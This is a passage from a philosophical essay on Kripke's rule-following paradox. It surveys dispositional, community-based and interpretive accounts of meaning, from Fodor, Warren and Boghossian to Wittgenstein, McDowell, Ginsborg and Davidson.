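A defender of the theory can reply that only dispositions in ideal conditions count, such as when Ana is sober, wide awake and looking from close range in good light. On this view, she means horse by "horse" because she would then apply the word to horses and nothing else.

Kripke argues that any description of these conditions will either fail to guarantee the right answers or assume what it should explain. To add trillion-digit numbers, Ana would have to live for tens of thousands of years with extra matter packed into her brain, and nobody knows what she would say then. She might go insane, or start to answer by a rule like quus. If we instead stipulate that she can carry out her intentions towards these numbers, she will give their sums if she intends to add. But the sceptic asked whether she intends to add or to quadd, so the account is circular.

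We can describe the good light and short distance that help a speaker recognize a horse without mentioning what anyone means. But Boghossian replies, in an argument Berg takes up, that a speaker's other beliefs can mislead her in any light. Suppose a farmer has convinced Ana that a rare breed of cow has a mane and no horns. She may then stand next to a horse at noon and say "cow". To rule this out, we would have to add that she has no false beliefs about horses or cows. But saying which beliefs are about horses assumes that they have content, and the theory was supposed to explain content without assuming any. Nor could we finish listing the misleading beliefs one by one in purely physical terms, because almost any belief can mislead someone who holds certain other beliefs.

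Guardo also questions whether these dispositions are Ana's own. A diamond cup would break when struck if someone first changed its structure into that of ordinary glass, but that doesn't make the cup fragile now. Similarly, we learn little about what Ana means with the brain she has from what she would say with an enlarged one. If we leave her brain alone and give her unlimited time, paper and pencils, the dispositions are hers, but she will keep making mistakes such as forgetting to carry the one.

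Appealing to ideal conditions rules out mistakes caused by fog or tiredness, but not those caused by false beliefs or bad habits. It answers the finitude objection only by relying on guesses about an imaginary brain.

### Later dispositional theories

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor tried to separate mistakes from correct uses without mentioning ideal conditions. Horses cause Ana to say "horse", and so do cows in fog. If horses stopped causing her to say it, cows would stop too, because they do so only by looking like horses. But if cows stopped, perhaps because she started carrying a torch, horses would still make her say "horse". Fodor called this one-way relation asymmetric dependence, and held that a word means the thing on which the other causes of its use depend.

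This handles the cow case well. One might object that horses, too, make Ana say "horse" only by looking a certain way, so the word should mean that look. Fodor could answer that Ana's use of the word does not depend on any single look or sound, since she can also recognise a horse from a whinny, a hoofprint or a smell.

Fodor's theory helps less with the problem that a speaker's dispositions are finite, because trillion-digit numbers don't cause Ana to say anything. To address this, Fodor appealed to laws that hold "everything else being equal", which are common in the sciences. Båve reports a dispute about whether such laws are acceptable for this purpose. It seems doubtful that they are.

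A physicist who ignores friction has a theory of how things move without it, but nobody has a theory of what Ana would do with numbers too long to hear in her lifetime. Fodor also doesn't explain why the more basic cause should set the standard for correct use.

Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020) gives a better answer on finitude, which Guardo finds promising, though he criticises the rest of the theory. Ana can't finish adding two trillion-digit numbers, but for each column she is disposed to add the two digits, write down the result and carry when necessary. Warren counts these linked dispositions as a composite disposition to give the sum. Ana actually has each of them, so Warren needs no imaginary brain. They also fit plus better than skaddition, because there is no column at which she is disposed to give up and write 5.

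To deal with error, Warren counts only answers that meet three conditions:

- The situation is normal, meaning that nothing inside or outside Ana interferes with the working of her mind.
- The answer is general, meaning that she gives it in the overwhelming majority of such situations.
- The answer is stable, meaning that she keeps returning to it as she checks and rechecks.

If Ana only occasionally forgets to carry, her answer of 115 fails these conditions and 125 meets them. If she always forgets, 115 meets them, and she doesn't mean plus.

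Berg gives several counterexamples to this. In one, Ana answers 5 on every prime-numbered attempt and gives the sum on the rest. A quarter of her first hundred answers will be 5, but only about 8% of her first million, and the share keeps falling towards zero. Her answers therefore count as stable for plus, even if she is deliberately following the rule about primes.

Suppose Ana can't tell elms from beeches and calls both "elm", even in broad daylight and however often she looks. On Warren's account, she means *elm or beech* and is never wrong. But she may know that elms and beeches are different trees and that "elm" is the word for only one of them. The case is also awkward for Fodor, because neither tree's tendency to make her say "elm" depends on the other's. Warren concedes that some errors may survive in normal situations. Berg replies that if Ana's dispositions in normal situations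 fix her meaning, her answers in those situations can't be errors. I think Berg is right, and this is the most serious problem for Warren's theory.

Båve starts again with a less demanding test. He thinks that nobody should have said that meaning plus requires a disposition to give sums, any more than having the concept of a prime number requires a disposition to recognise every prime. A concept requires only a disposition to do something obvious with it. His worked example is the concept *and*. A thinker has it if there is some concept she uses in the following way, sufficiently often over a long enough period:

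- When she considers inferring one half of a combined thought from the whole, and has no reason that moves her not to, she immediately infers it.
- When she considers inferring the combined thought from its two halves, and has no reason that moves her not to, she immediately infers that.

Inferences this simple leave little room for error. The clause about reasons covers people like Peter, who has odd views about vixens, and "sufficiently often" allows for the occasional misfiring neuron. Båve answers the finitude objection by saying that Ana can't consider thoughts too long for her to entertain, so her failure to draw inferences from them doesn't count against her. He accepts that she would have to draw those inferences if she could entertain the thoughts. Kripke would presumably ask how anyone knows that she would draw them.

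Båve offers a test for whether someone has a concept, but he deliberately sets aside the question of how dispositions could determine what falls under it. That question matters more for *horse* than for *and*. He suggests that someone has the concept *horse* if she believes that the thing in front of her is a horse when she has a perception of the horsey kind and no reason to resist. A cow in fog can produce a perception of that kind. So Ana passes the test for *horse*, but she seems to pass it equally well for *horse, or cow that looks like one*, and she is wrong about the cow only if her concept is *horse*.

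### Which dispositions count

Guardo raises an objection that would hold even if one of these theories matched our ordinary judgements in every case. Ana now has both dispositions to answer in certain ways when sober and dispositions to answer in other ways when drunk. Any theorist who says the sober ones fix her meaning has to explain why. He can't say they lead to the right answers, because which answers are right depends on what "+" means, and that depends on which dispositions count.

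Guardo argues that this demand is fair, even though every scientific reduction has to stop somewhere, because scientists do meet it. Neuroscientists who locate general knowledge, such as the knowledge that elephants have trunks, in the neocortex can cite evidence from brain-damaged patients and scans, and can sketch how the neocortex produces such knowledge. He sees no comparable evidence or explanation connecting sober dispositions to correctness.

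A dispositional theorist could point to Ana's corrections. When the fog lifts, she takes back what she said about the cows, but she doesn't take back her daylight answers when night falls. If she had meant *horse, or cow on a dark, foggy night*, she would have had nothing to take back. This is good evidence that she meant horse, and an observer who can predict both her answers and her retractions knows a good deal more about her concept. But retractions are further dispositions, and she can retract a true answer when someone misleads her. We would have to count only the retractions she makes when she is better informed than before, and Berg objects that this again assumes facts about content.

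Ana's dispositions might therefore be good evidence of what she means without constituting her meaning. Several philosophers hold that her meaning plus is a fact of its own kind, irreducible to anything else about her. Kripke called this move "desperate" because he found it mysterious how a state of a finite mind could already cover every sum. Crispin Wright answered that ordinary intentions do this all the time. For example, a landowner's intention to prosecute anyone who trespasses covers countless people he has never thought of. Boghossian also concludes that the fact is irreducible. A drawback of this view is that its defenders have less to say about why Ana's answers are evidence of what she means.

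### Agreement with the community

Kripke offered another solution on Wittgenstein's behalf. If no one means anything by any word, the sceptic's conclusion is meaningless too, so we can't simply accept it. On this solution, no fact about Ana makes her mean plus, but our talk about meaning never needed such a fact. Instead of asking what would make "Ana means plus" true, on this view, we should ask when people are entitled to assert it and what they gain from doing so.

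According to Kripke, we may say that Ana means plus if her answers agree often enough with the ones we are inclined to give. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his example of a shop. A customer gives the grocer a slip that reads "five red apples", and the grocer counts to five, handing over an apple at each number. Because they agree on how to apply these words, each can credit the other with the concepts *five*, *red* and *apple*, without looking into the other's mind or settling what the other would say about numbers too large for anyone to use. Crediting people with concepts in this way helps others know whom they can rely on. For example, the customer can send a child with the slip and expect to receive five apples.

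Suppose the apples cost 68 pence and a loaf costs 57, and the grocer adds them up and asks for 5 pence. If he does this once, it is a slip. If he does it with every bill of that kind and won't accept correction, his customers will stop saying that he means plus, and his employer will put someone else on the till.

Customers who have noticed the pattern can predict that this grocer will ask for 5 pence, but they can no longer predict him by adding up the bill themselves. So on Kripke's view, a successful prediction supports crediting someone with our concept only if we made it by giving our own answer, as the observer who looked at each of Ana's chips did. The observer who copied out last month's table could predict a grocer who means quus just as well.

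This view avoids the objections to the dispositional theory because it doesn't require anyone's dispositions to pick out a function. It also makes sense of the idea that Ana is wrong. Kripke argues that if she had lived alone on an island since birth, whatever seemed right to her would be right, because there would be nothing to compare her answers with. Among other people, she can be certain of 115 and the others can still be entitled to correct her. Quine, in his later work, explained people's agreement by natural selection, whereas Kripke's Wittgenstein treats it as a brute fact.

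### When the whole community is wrong

Boghossian argued against the view that a community's dispositions fix correct use. If one person can mistake a cow for a horse in the fog, so can everyone else in the village, and the villagers' answers then fit *horse, or cow on a dark, foggy night* just as Ana's did. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn pointed out that a community's dispositions are finite too, so they fit both plus and some version of skaddition. And if whatever seems right to Ana on her island is right, then whatever seems right to the whole community is right as well, and it is hard to see how adding people introduces a standard.

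Consulting more speakers doesn't solve the problem. If each villager independently identifies an animal correctly nine times in ten, the majority in a group of three will be right 97.2% of the time, and in a group of eleven about 99.97%. But no finite group's majority is infallible, and in fog the villagers don't err independently. If the same cow makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right, the majority in a larger group is even more likely to be wrong. The calculation also assumes there is a right answer, which is what a dispositional account has to explain.

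A follower of Kripke can reply that the objection is aimed at a theory Kripke didn't hold. As Boghossian acknowledges, Kripke says explicitly that he isn't giving necessary and sufficient conditions for following a rule. He describes when people assert and withdraw things, rather than defining a horse as whatever the village calls one, and people sometimes say that everyone was wrong. If one farmer takes a torch into the field and reports a cow, the others will go and look, and then they will all take back what they said. The practice therefore allows for a mistake that everyone makes, as long as someone could discover it.

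This answers the objection about the cows, but it weakens the case for needing a community, because Ana, alone on her island, could also walk up to the animal with a torch. Blackburn argues that a solitary person can check what she says now against signs and records she made earlier, and that a community does nothing more when it checks itself. A defender of Kripke might object that only Ana's own confidence decides which of her two answers stands, but the same is true of a village that changes its mind.

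Boghossian also doubts that our practice mentions the community in the way Kripke says. We might use the rule that it is warranted to assert that Jones means addition by "+" if he has given the sum in reply to most of the problems put to him so far. This rule mentions arithmetic, which the sceptic never questioned, but no person other than Jones. The best reply is that whoever applies the rule has to work out the sums himself, so in practice he compares Jones's answers with his own. That is true, but it shows only that a second person is needed to credit Jones with a concept, not for Jones to have one. Boghossian also argues that since Kripke claims only to describe what we do, he could conclude at most that our language is shared, not that a solitary language is impossible.

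Paul Horwich drops the scepticism and argues that the dispositions of a speaker's community fix what her words mean. This gives the right result for the trees, because Ana's "elm" means elm even when she applies it to beeches, so she is wrong about the beeches. Horwich answers the objection about "ought" by saying that we accept general principles, such as that one should believe what is true. These turn plain facts into reasons, so if 68 + 57 is 125, Ana ought to believe it. But his theory still faces Blackburn's point about finitude and Boghossian's cows, since both concern what a whole community would say. John McDowell, who also ties meaning to a community's customs, thinks that both sides start from a mistaken assumption, that understanding a rule always means interpreting it.

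## The objection that agreement is in judgements, not in utterances

Kripke drew from Wittgenstein the view that people may say Ana means plus if her answers agree often enough with theirs. Wittgenstein himself writes in *Philosophical Investigations* (2009, first published in 1953) that people can communicate in a language only if they agree in judgements as well as in definitions. But an observer who predicts Ana's assent predicts an utterance, or an equivalent nod or key press. So a critic can object that the observer's 98 correct predictions concern the wrong kind of agreement.

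### What Wittgenstein says has to agree

The book's numbered remarks on agreement come after some odd cases of people who seem to be following a rule. In one of them, a man runs one point of a pair of compasses along a line and draws a second line with the other point. He keeps opening and closing the compasses, apparently with great precision, while watching the first line the whole time. But nobody who watches him can find any regularity in what he does, or learn to do it from him. Wittgenstein says that the first line is not a rule, even though the man seems to take his direction from it.

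Ordinary calculation is different. Wittgenstein remarks in §240 that mathematicians don't come to blows over whether somebody has followed a rule, and he regards this agreement as part of the scaffolding on which language rests.

In §241, an imaginary questioner then asks Wittgenstein whether human agreement decides what is true and what is false. He replies that what human beings say is true or false, and that they agree in the language they use. He calls this agreement in "form of life" and distinguishes it from agreement in opinions. Hacker notes that the phrase "form of life" occurs only three times in the book. Here it seems to cover the activities and reactions that speakers share and take for granted, such as calling a certain colour blue.

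Wittgenstein makes the claim about judgements in §242 and explains it by comparison with measuring. Suppose Ana and Bea both define length in metres by laying a metre rule end over end along the table and counting. Ana gets 2.0 and Bea gets 3.4. They try again and get 1.1 and 2.7, and neither can find fault in what the other did. If this happened with every table, they would still have the same definition, but we wouldn't say they were measuring anything. What we call measuring depends partly on people getting fairly constant results.

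Colour words work the same way. Ana and Bea may both define green as the colour of grass and point to the same lawn. If they then disagreed about most of the chips, the definition wouldn't settle the disagreement, because they would be applying it differently. They could apply any further definition differently too.

When Wittgenstein says that the agreement is not in opinions, he is probably distinguishing what people can dispute from what they must share in order to dispute it. That would explain how he can include "this chip is green" in the agreement, even though it sounds like an opinion. Two economists who disagree about whether a country is in recession still agree about which of two numbers is larger and which month comes after May. Unless they shared many routine judgements like these, it would be hard to say what they were disagreeing about. Wittgenstein asks only for "a certain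 constancy", which leaves room for disagreement about borderline chips.

Wittgenstein admits that the requirement seems to abolish logic, presumably because logic treats truth as independent of what anyone accepts, and the requirement seems to make truth depend on consensus. He answers that describing a method of measurement is one thing, and obtaining and stating a result is another. If every tape measure in a country came from one factory that printed each metre a centimetre short, everyone who measured a two-metre table would get about 2.02 metres, and everyone would be wrong. Their results must be fairly constant for them to be measuring, but the length of the table makes a result true or false.

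### The objection in steps

Wittgenstein doesn't apply any of this to experiments on assent. A critic who does could argue as follows:

1. Two speakers share a concept only if they largely agree in the judgements they make with it.
2. One utterance can express different judgements on different occasions, or none, and different utterances can express the same judgement.
3. An observer who predicts when Ana will say yes has predicted an utterance.
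4. So his success does not by itself show which judgement she makes, or that she makes one.
5. So it does not by itself show that she shares his concept.
6. Agreement in judgements doesn't make those judgements true. So even if the observer knew that Ana's judgements agreed with his, he could not conclude from this alone that they were applying the concept correctly.

Step 2 carries most of the weight, and it is easy to illustrate. Jonas, in the table below, speaks German.

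| | Same judgement | Different judgements, or a judgement on one side only |
|---|---|---|
| **Same utterance** | Ana and Bea look at the same chip and both say "green". | Ana and Bea both say "I am hungry". Ana says "green" and so does a recording. |
| **Different utterances** | Ana says "green" of a chip and Jonas says "grün" of it. | Ana says "green" of one chip and Jonas says "rot" of another. |

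If Ana and Bea both say "I am hungry" but only Ana is hungry, Ana's statement is true and Bea's is false, so they can't have made the same judgement. To agree with Ana, Bea would have to say "You are hungry". Someone who counted matching utterances would wrongly count the two uses of "I am hungry" as agreement, and would miss the agreement between Ana's "I am hungry" and Bea's "You are hungry". Ana and Bea do share the concept of hunger, which shows that people can use the same concept to make different judgements.

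The recording plays from a loudspeaker whenever a light sensor detects a green chip. An observer who knows the wiring can predict whether it will play 100 times out of 100. The recording matches Ana on every chip, but it makes no judgements.

Wittgenstein's remarks suggest that the difference between Ana and the loudspeaker lies in what surrounds their words, not in something inside Ana. He says that someone might teach a dog to howl on certain occasions as if it were in pain, but the howling would not be pretence, because it would lack the right surroundings. The recording similarly lacks the surroundings that Ana's words have. She hesitates over some chips, looks again in better light, hands over a chip when someone asks for a green one, and takes an answer back when she finds that she was wrong. So we can distinguish judgements from utterances without treating a judgement as a hidden object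 behind the words.

### McDowell on sounds matched to circumstances

The table is based on the assumption that some utterances express judgements, and it raises doubts only about which judgements they express. McDowell (1984) goes further in *Wittgenstein on following a rule*, arguing that if we describe people's behaviour only as sounds that match certain circumstances, we will never arrive at judgement, meaning or correctness, however well the sounds match.

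McGinn, in *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground*, says McDowell is attacking the view that the responses a community's members are inclined to give somehow determine what counts as correct in a new case. McDowell found this view in Crispin Wright's reading of Wittgenstein. On that reading, the community can correct Ana but has no standard to meet itself. McDowell objects that we would then lose the ordinary idea that a chip is green whether or not anyone ever judges that it is, and he calls this consequence a kind of idealism.

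McDowell thinks philosophers reach this view because they are trying to escape a regress. If understanding "green" always meant interpreting it, each interpretation would itself need interpreting before anyone could apply it. So they say that at the most basic level speakers respond without interpreting. McDowell agrees that speakers often do this, but he objects to the further assumption that, at this level, there is nothing except sounds and the circumstances in which people make them.

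A clap of thunder sets off nine car alarms in a street, and a tenth alarm stays silent. The tenth is out of step, but it hasn't contradicted the others or made a mistake about the thunder. A thousand more alarms would make it more unusual without making it wrong. If speakers were like this, Ana could say "brown" when everyone else said "green", and all we could report would be that her sound was a rare one. (Engineers can say that the tenth alarm is faulty, but they are judging it by what they built it to do.)

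McDowell himself holds that a response can be immediate and still follow a rule, because it belongs to a custom. People who have grown up with the custom hear Ana say that the chip is green, rather than hearing a noise and then working out what it means. McDowell thinks a capacity for a "meeting of minds" holds speakers together, not a match in outward behaviour that any stranger could record. The observer who predicted Ana's answers by looking at the chips himself may well have this capacity, but the one who copied last month's answers doesn't need it.

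A defender of dispositions can reply that McDowell has shown something only about descriptions, and that meaning might still depend on the facts described. If we describe a banknote only as paper and ink in a certain pattern, we leave out that it is worth ten pounds. It doesn't follow that its value depends on anything beyond the physical facts, which include the history of the bank and everything people do with notes. Perhaps the sounds people make, the circumstances and the history together settle what "green" means, even though a description in those terms wouldn't mention meaning.

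McDowell could accept this. His argument doesn't require that two speakers could be alike in every physical respect, with the same history and surroundings, and still mean different things. But he could say that a list of the sounds a speaker makes will tell us what the speaker means only if we can already hear those sounds as speech. I think this is right about how people normally understand each other. It is less clear that no one could ever work out the meaning from such a list. McDowell also does little to help his opponents understand how a custom, unlike a mere regularity, makes some responses correct.

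### Stroud on explaining meaning from outside

In *Meaning, understanding, and practice* (2000), Barry Stroud reaches a related conclusion by considering what an explanation of meaning must do. An anthropologist can report what Ana means by "green" in two ways. He can write that she uses "green" to say that things are green, which is true but helps only readers who already understand the word. Or he can write that she makes a certain sound when light of a certain kind reaches her eyes. Someone who had never thought about colours could follow the second report, but wouldn't learn from it that Ana had said anything.

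Stroud concludes that nobody can explain meaning without taking some meaning for granted. He accepts that the meaning of a word lies in its use, but thinks we have to describe the use as asking, asserting, ordering and so on, and such descriptions already involve meaning. He also questions whether we can explain how someone understands one thing without implying that she understands many others. To credit Ana with the judgement that a chip is green, we probably have to assume she knows that a chip can't be green and red all over, and that it keeps its colour when someone turns off the lamp. The record of her answers to "Green?" contains no direct evidence that she knows either of these things.

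Hannah Ginsborg replies in *Inside and Outside Language* (2011) that Stroud hasn't given enough reason for this conclusion. Stroud denies that grasping a meaning guides speakers or instructs them in what to say. Ginsborg thinks Stroud has no reason to accept Kripke's arguments against dispositional theories, because those arguments depend on the idea of guidance.

She also argues that Stroud confuses two senses in which an explanation can come "from outside" language. One way to separate them is to distinguish explaining language without having one from describing what speakers do without using the word "means" or anything equivalent. Nobody can do the first, but that doesn't show that a person who has a language can't do the second. It also doesn't show that anyone has done it.

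### How a defender of assent can reply

Quine's linguist compares "Gavagai" with "Rabbit" and "Evet" with "yes", so it doesn't matter to him if speakers express the same judgement in different words. He can also handle "I am hungry" by asking both women the same question, "Is Bea hungry?". The objection therefore fails against anyone who compares assents through translation, as long as the translation is right.

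A translation is hard to verify. The informant's answers also fit a translation of "gavagai" as *undetached rabbit part*, so agreement between translated sentences may still conceal a difference in concepts. A recording can also produce the right utterance without making a judgement. If the linguist asks it whether the chip is the colour of grass, it stays silent, where an English speaker would answer. But an engineer could add a second recording for that question and a third for the next one. A translator can't tell us how many recordings the device would need before it was making judgements, because he starts by assuming that there is something to translate.

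A better reply is that people find out about one another's judgements only through what they say and do. Wittgenstein gives some support for this. He imagines that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle", and that no one can look into anyone else's box. He argues that if the word "beetle" had a use among these people, the thing in the box would not be part of that use, and the box might even be empty. He is discussing pain, but if judgements were like the beetles, Ana and Bea could never find out whether they agreed in them. So anyone who thinks language depends on agreement in judgements should accept that behaviour makes judgements known.

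Wittgenstein also imagines people who speak only to themselves as they work. An explorer who watches and listens to them might manage to translate their language, and he could then predict their actions because he would hear them making decisions. The explorer understands the people before he predicts their actions, whereas Ana's observer hopes that successful predictions will lead him to understand her. Still, Wittgenstein allows that the explorer might come to understand them starting from only what he can see and hear.

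If this is right, the objection threatens the constitutive claim but not the evidential claim. As the recording shows, predictable assent is not the same as a shared judgement, but it can still be evidence of one. The evidence is stronger if the observer also sees how Ana sorts the chips and what she fetches when asked for a green one.

McDowell could still ask what entitles the observer to treat a sound as evidence of a judgement. People trust a barometer because others have checked its readings against the weather, which they could observe independently. Nobody can check Ana's answers against her judgements like this, since everything else the observer knows about her judgements also comes from her behaviour. Her answers can still be evidence of her judgements, but only if the observer connects the two with an assumption from a theory of interpretation, such as Davidson's rule that we should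 interpret speakers so that most of what they believe is true.

Kemp sees much less conflict here. He reads Wittgenstein's agreement in judgements as a matter of shared dispositions, which puts it close to Quine. On this reading, it is a contingent fact that people nearly always go on in ways they jointly recognise as correct, and Kemp leaves it to scientists, historians and anthropologists to explain why. He likens our confidence that a community will keep agreeing to our confidence that the Moon will stay in its orbit. We can rely on both, although neither is a truth of logic. Kemp also thinks a person shows she has grasped addition by being open to correction when her answers don't match other people's.

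He is probably right that Wittgenstein didn't mean to add a hidden mental event to the utterance. But people who recognise an answer as correct are doing more than making the same sound. A follower of Quine who wants to use only dispositions has to explain what this recognition is, and if it consists in further sounds, McDowell can repeat his objection.

### Ginsborg's child who counts by twos

In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, Ginsborg (2011) tries to describe this recognition without assuming that the speaker already has a rule or concept in mind. She wants a position between dispositional theories, which leave out what Ana ought to say, and the view that meaning is irreducible, which makes it hard to see why meaning helps us predict what Ana will say.

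Ginsborg's main example is a child who has learned to count by twos by copying other people, much as children learn to count by ones. The child can't answer "What is 40 plus 2?" and perhaps doesn't understand the question. When she counts by twos and reaches 40, she says 42 next without hesitating. An adult then asks whether she should have said 43. She is surprised, and although she can't give a reason for her answer, she insists that 42 comes next or that it fits what she has been doing.

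According to Ginsborg, the child takes 42 to be the appropriate answer without appealing to any rule. She calls this kind of appropriateness "primitive normativity". On her view, Ana can claim that 125 fits how she has used "plus" so far before anybody has settled what she meant by it. Kripke's sceptic assumes instead that Ana can be confident she should say 125 only if she already knows that she meant plus. For Ginsborg, to mean addition is to be disposed to answer such questions with the sum and to take each answer, as one gives it, to fit one's earlier uses in this primitive way.

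This account explains well how Ana differs from the recording. Both produce "green" for the right chips, but the loudspeaker doesn't take its output to fit anything. The account also suggests a further test, in which the observer asks Ana "Shouldn't you have said blue?" and sees whether she is puzzled, gives in at once or looks at the chip again. An engineer could build a machine that acted puzzled, so the test gives evidence but not proof.

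The account works better for "green" than for "plus". Most people can't say why they call a leaf green, and they don't need to. As Wittgenstein points out, using a word without justification is not the same as using it wrongly. But when Ana adds 68 and 57, she carries the one, and she could go through the steps if someone challenged her. Miller (2019), in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity*, argues that Ginsborg is wrong to deny that a speaker's understanding guides her use of a word. He also thinks Ginsborg has no adequate answer to the objection that our dispositions are finite.

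Taking an answer to be appropriate doesn't make it so. If Ana always forgets to carry, 115 will seem to her to fit everything she has done before. Ginsborg could reply, as dispositional theorists do, that Ana's carelessness interferes with her disposition to give the sum. But then the disposition is again what separates correct answers from mistakes, and Ana's sense that an answer fits doesn't help.

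Thornton (2015), in *bootstrapping conceptual normativity*, distinguishes two ways to understand Ginsborg's view of what goes on in the child's mind. On the first, the child has no conception of what makes 42 appropriate. On the second, she has a local conception, perhaps only that this number goes after that one. Thornton rejects the first, and it is indeed hard to see how, on that reading, the child's state would differ from a feeling of comfort that accompanies some sounds and not others. But if she thinks that 42 goes after 40, she is already making a judgement, and the sceptic can reinterpret "goes after" as he reinterpreted "+". Haddock (2011), in *Meaning, Justification, and 'Primitive Normativity'*, also criticises Ginsborg's claim that her account escapes Kripke's regress.

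Ginsborg can answer that she never claimed to explain meaning by behaviour alone. She says that her account is only partly reductionist and that its starting point is already normative. So it may explain how a child gets from a simple sense of what comes next to the concept of addition, but if Thornton is right, it doesn't explain how anyone acquires a first concept.

### Whether shared judgement could show that a concept is correct

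Wittgenstein suggests that we can understand how people could form different concepts if we imagine that some very general facts of nature are different. He is addressing anyone who "believes that certain concepts are absolutely the correct ones" and that people with other concepts have failed to realise something. For example, two people who agree in all their judgements about colour might conclude that green is the right concept to have.

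Hertzberg (2007), in *Very General Facts of Nature*, connects this with another of Wittgenstein's examples. If lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no obvious reason, there would be no point in weighing them to fix a price. Hertzberg thinks Wittgenstein should have gone further and said that in such a world nothing anyone did with cheese and a balance would count as weighing it. We could similarly imagine that every surface changed colour every few seconds, as a cuttlefish can. People there might have words for sequences of changes and no word for a thing that is green, and it would be unfair to say that they had overlooked something.

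Hertzberg sees two ways to take the remark. Wittgenstein could mean that concepts are correct or incorrect relative to the circumstances in which people use them, so that a philosopher who knew the circumstances could judge the concepts. Hertzberg doubts this, because elsewhere Wittgenstein contrasts grammar with cookery. Cookery has an aim apart from its rules, so someone who follows the wrong rules cooks badly, whereas someone who follows different rules of grammar isn't saying anything wrong but is speaking of something else. Hertzberg therefore concludes that there is no independent standard for concepts, and that we look at people's circumstances to understand their concepts, not to judge them. He adds that calling a whale a fish became an error only when people adopted a new way of classifying animals.

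If Hertzberg is right, shared judgement could not show that a concept is absolutely correct, because people make their judgements with the concepts they have. Berinmo speakers can agree that a sky-blue chip is *nol* and English speakers can agree that it isn't green, and both groups are right. Their agreement shows that both concepts work well enough for people to use them together, which they could not do if chips changed colour every few seconds.

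The whale is a harder case than Hertzberg allows. Zoologists who stopped grouping whales with fish had learned that whales breathe air and suckle their young, and it seems natural to say that they had realised something. They wanted a classification that would help them explain anatomy and descent. That aim is independent of the rules of classification, so in this respect zoology is more like cookery than grammar, and its concepts can serve the aim well or badly. But agreement doesn't show that a concept is better, since sailors who counted whales as fish could have agreed perfectly about which animals to call fish. *Green* has no single purpose of that kind, and English speakers who agree about every green chip have no reason to tell Berinmo speakers that *nol* is a mistake.

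## Davidson's use of assent to find belief and meaning together

To tell whether Berinmo speakers are right about which chips are *nol*, we have to work out what *nol* means, and the main evidence for that is what they say yes and no to. But whether a speaker says yes depends on both what the sentence means and what the speaker believes. Suppose a German called Kurt says yes to "Es regnet" while the sun is shining. The sentence may mean that it is raining, in which case Kurt's belief is false, or that the sun is shining, in which case his belief is true. We could work out the meaning if we knew what he believed, or his belief if we knew what the sentence means, but we can't work out either from his yes alone.

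The American philosopher Donald Davidson, a student of Quine's, proposed a way to find belief and meaning together in his essay "Radical Interpretation" (1973). He started from Quine's radical translation, in which a linguist learns a language with no prior knowledge of it. Quine's linguist pairs foreign sentences with sentences of his own, but Davidson's interpreter has to know what would make each foreign sentence true. Pairing sentences doesn't guarantee this knowledge, since someone could learn from a phrase book that "Es regnet" matches "Il pleut" without knowing that either is about rain.

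### From holding true to truth conditions

The interpreter starts from the sentences that Kurt holds true, meaning those he accepts, whether or not he says so. She can often know that people hold a sentence true without knowing what it means. For example, if she sees people queue to sign a declaration in a script she can't read, she can be fairly sure that they accept it.

Holding true is an attitude of mind, so Davidson gave up Quine's hope of describing the evidence purely as behaviour. *Davidsons philosophy of language of the field linguist* quotes him as saying that he despaired of behaviourism. He therefore doesn't have to define a yes in terms of sounds or muscles, which George thought Quine had failed to do. Using this attitude as evidence isn't circular, because an interpreter can know that Kurt accepts a sentence without knowing what it means. But Davidson can't explain meaning to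 someone who wants an explanation without mental attitudes. The interpreter can also correct her evidence, for example by discarding a yes if she later decides that Kurt was joking.

She wants a theory that states, for every sentence Kurt could use, the conditions under which it would be true. Among other things, the theory should imply this:

"Es regnet", spoken by Kurt at a given time, is true if and only if it is raining near Kurt at that time.

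Philosophers call statements of this form T-sentences. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski used them to define truth for formal languages, and took it for granted which sentences translate which. Davidson reversed the procedure by assuming that the interpreter already understands what truth is and using truth to find out what sentences mean.

Kurt can use endlessly many sentences, so the theory can't list them all. It needs a finite set of rules for words and for ways of combining them. Suppose it includes the conditions under which "Es regnet" and "Es ist kalt" are true, and a rule that two sentences joined by "und" make a true sentence exactly when both are true. The truth conditions of "Es regnet und es ist kalt" then follow, even if nobody has ever said that sentence.

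According to *Davidson*, an online commentary on the essay, the interpreter works in three stages:

1. She looks for names, predicates and the words that do the work of "and", "not", "all" and "is the same as", so that she can see the logical structure of Kurt's sentences.
2. She turns to sentences whose truth depends on who says them and when, such as "Es regnet", and matches them with what is happening around him.
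3. She interprets the remaining sentences.

At the second stage she may find that, other things being equal, Kurt holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him and not otherwise. She wants to conclude that the sentence *is* true when it is raining near him, but this doesn't follow, because he might hold it true whenever it rains and be wrong each time. Davidson fills the gap with the principle of charity. Following it, she interprets Kurt so that his beliefs come out largely true and consistent by her own standards, and assumes that, in a large range of simple cases, a belief is about whatever causes it. If she can't interpret a creature this way, Davidson says, she has no reason to think it has beliefs or says anything.

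A T-sentence can be true and still fail to give the meaning of the sentence it describes. For example, it is true that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if grass is green, because snow is white and grass is green. An interpreter who relied on this T-sentence would correctly predict that Kurt says yes to "Schnee ist weiß". The interpreter can discover the mistake by checking how Kurt responds to other sentences with the same words, since he will say yes to "Das ist Schnee" in front of a snowdrift and no in front of a lawn.

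### Forty days of "Es regnet"

Suppose the interpreter visits Kurt on 40 days, 20 rainy and 20 dry, and each time asks him whether he accepts "Es regnet". He says yes on 18 of the rainy days and one of the dry ones. The exceptions are days 7 and 16, when he says no in the rain, and day 31, when he says yes although it is dry. She compares three readings.

| What "Es regnet" might mean | Days on which Kurt is right | Days on which he is wrong |
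|---|---|---|
| It is raining. | 37 | 3 |
| It is dry. | 3 | 37 |
| It is raining and this is not day 7 or day 16, or else this is day 31. | 40 | 0 |

Charity rules out the second reading, because it would make Kurt wrong on 37 days out of 40 about something he can usually see from his window. But if charity required only making as many of his answers true as possible, the interpreter would have to choose the third reading over the first.

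The third reading's perfect score is very weak evidence that it is correct, because anyone can produce a reading with no errors for any record of 40 answers by listing the days on which Kurt said yes, even if he tossed a coin each day. The first reading could have failed, since someone who answered by tossing a coin would match the weather on 37 or more of the 40 days only about once in 100 million attempts.

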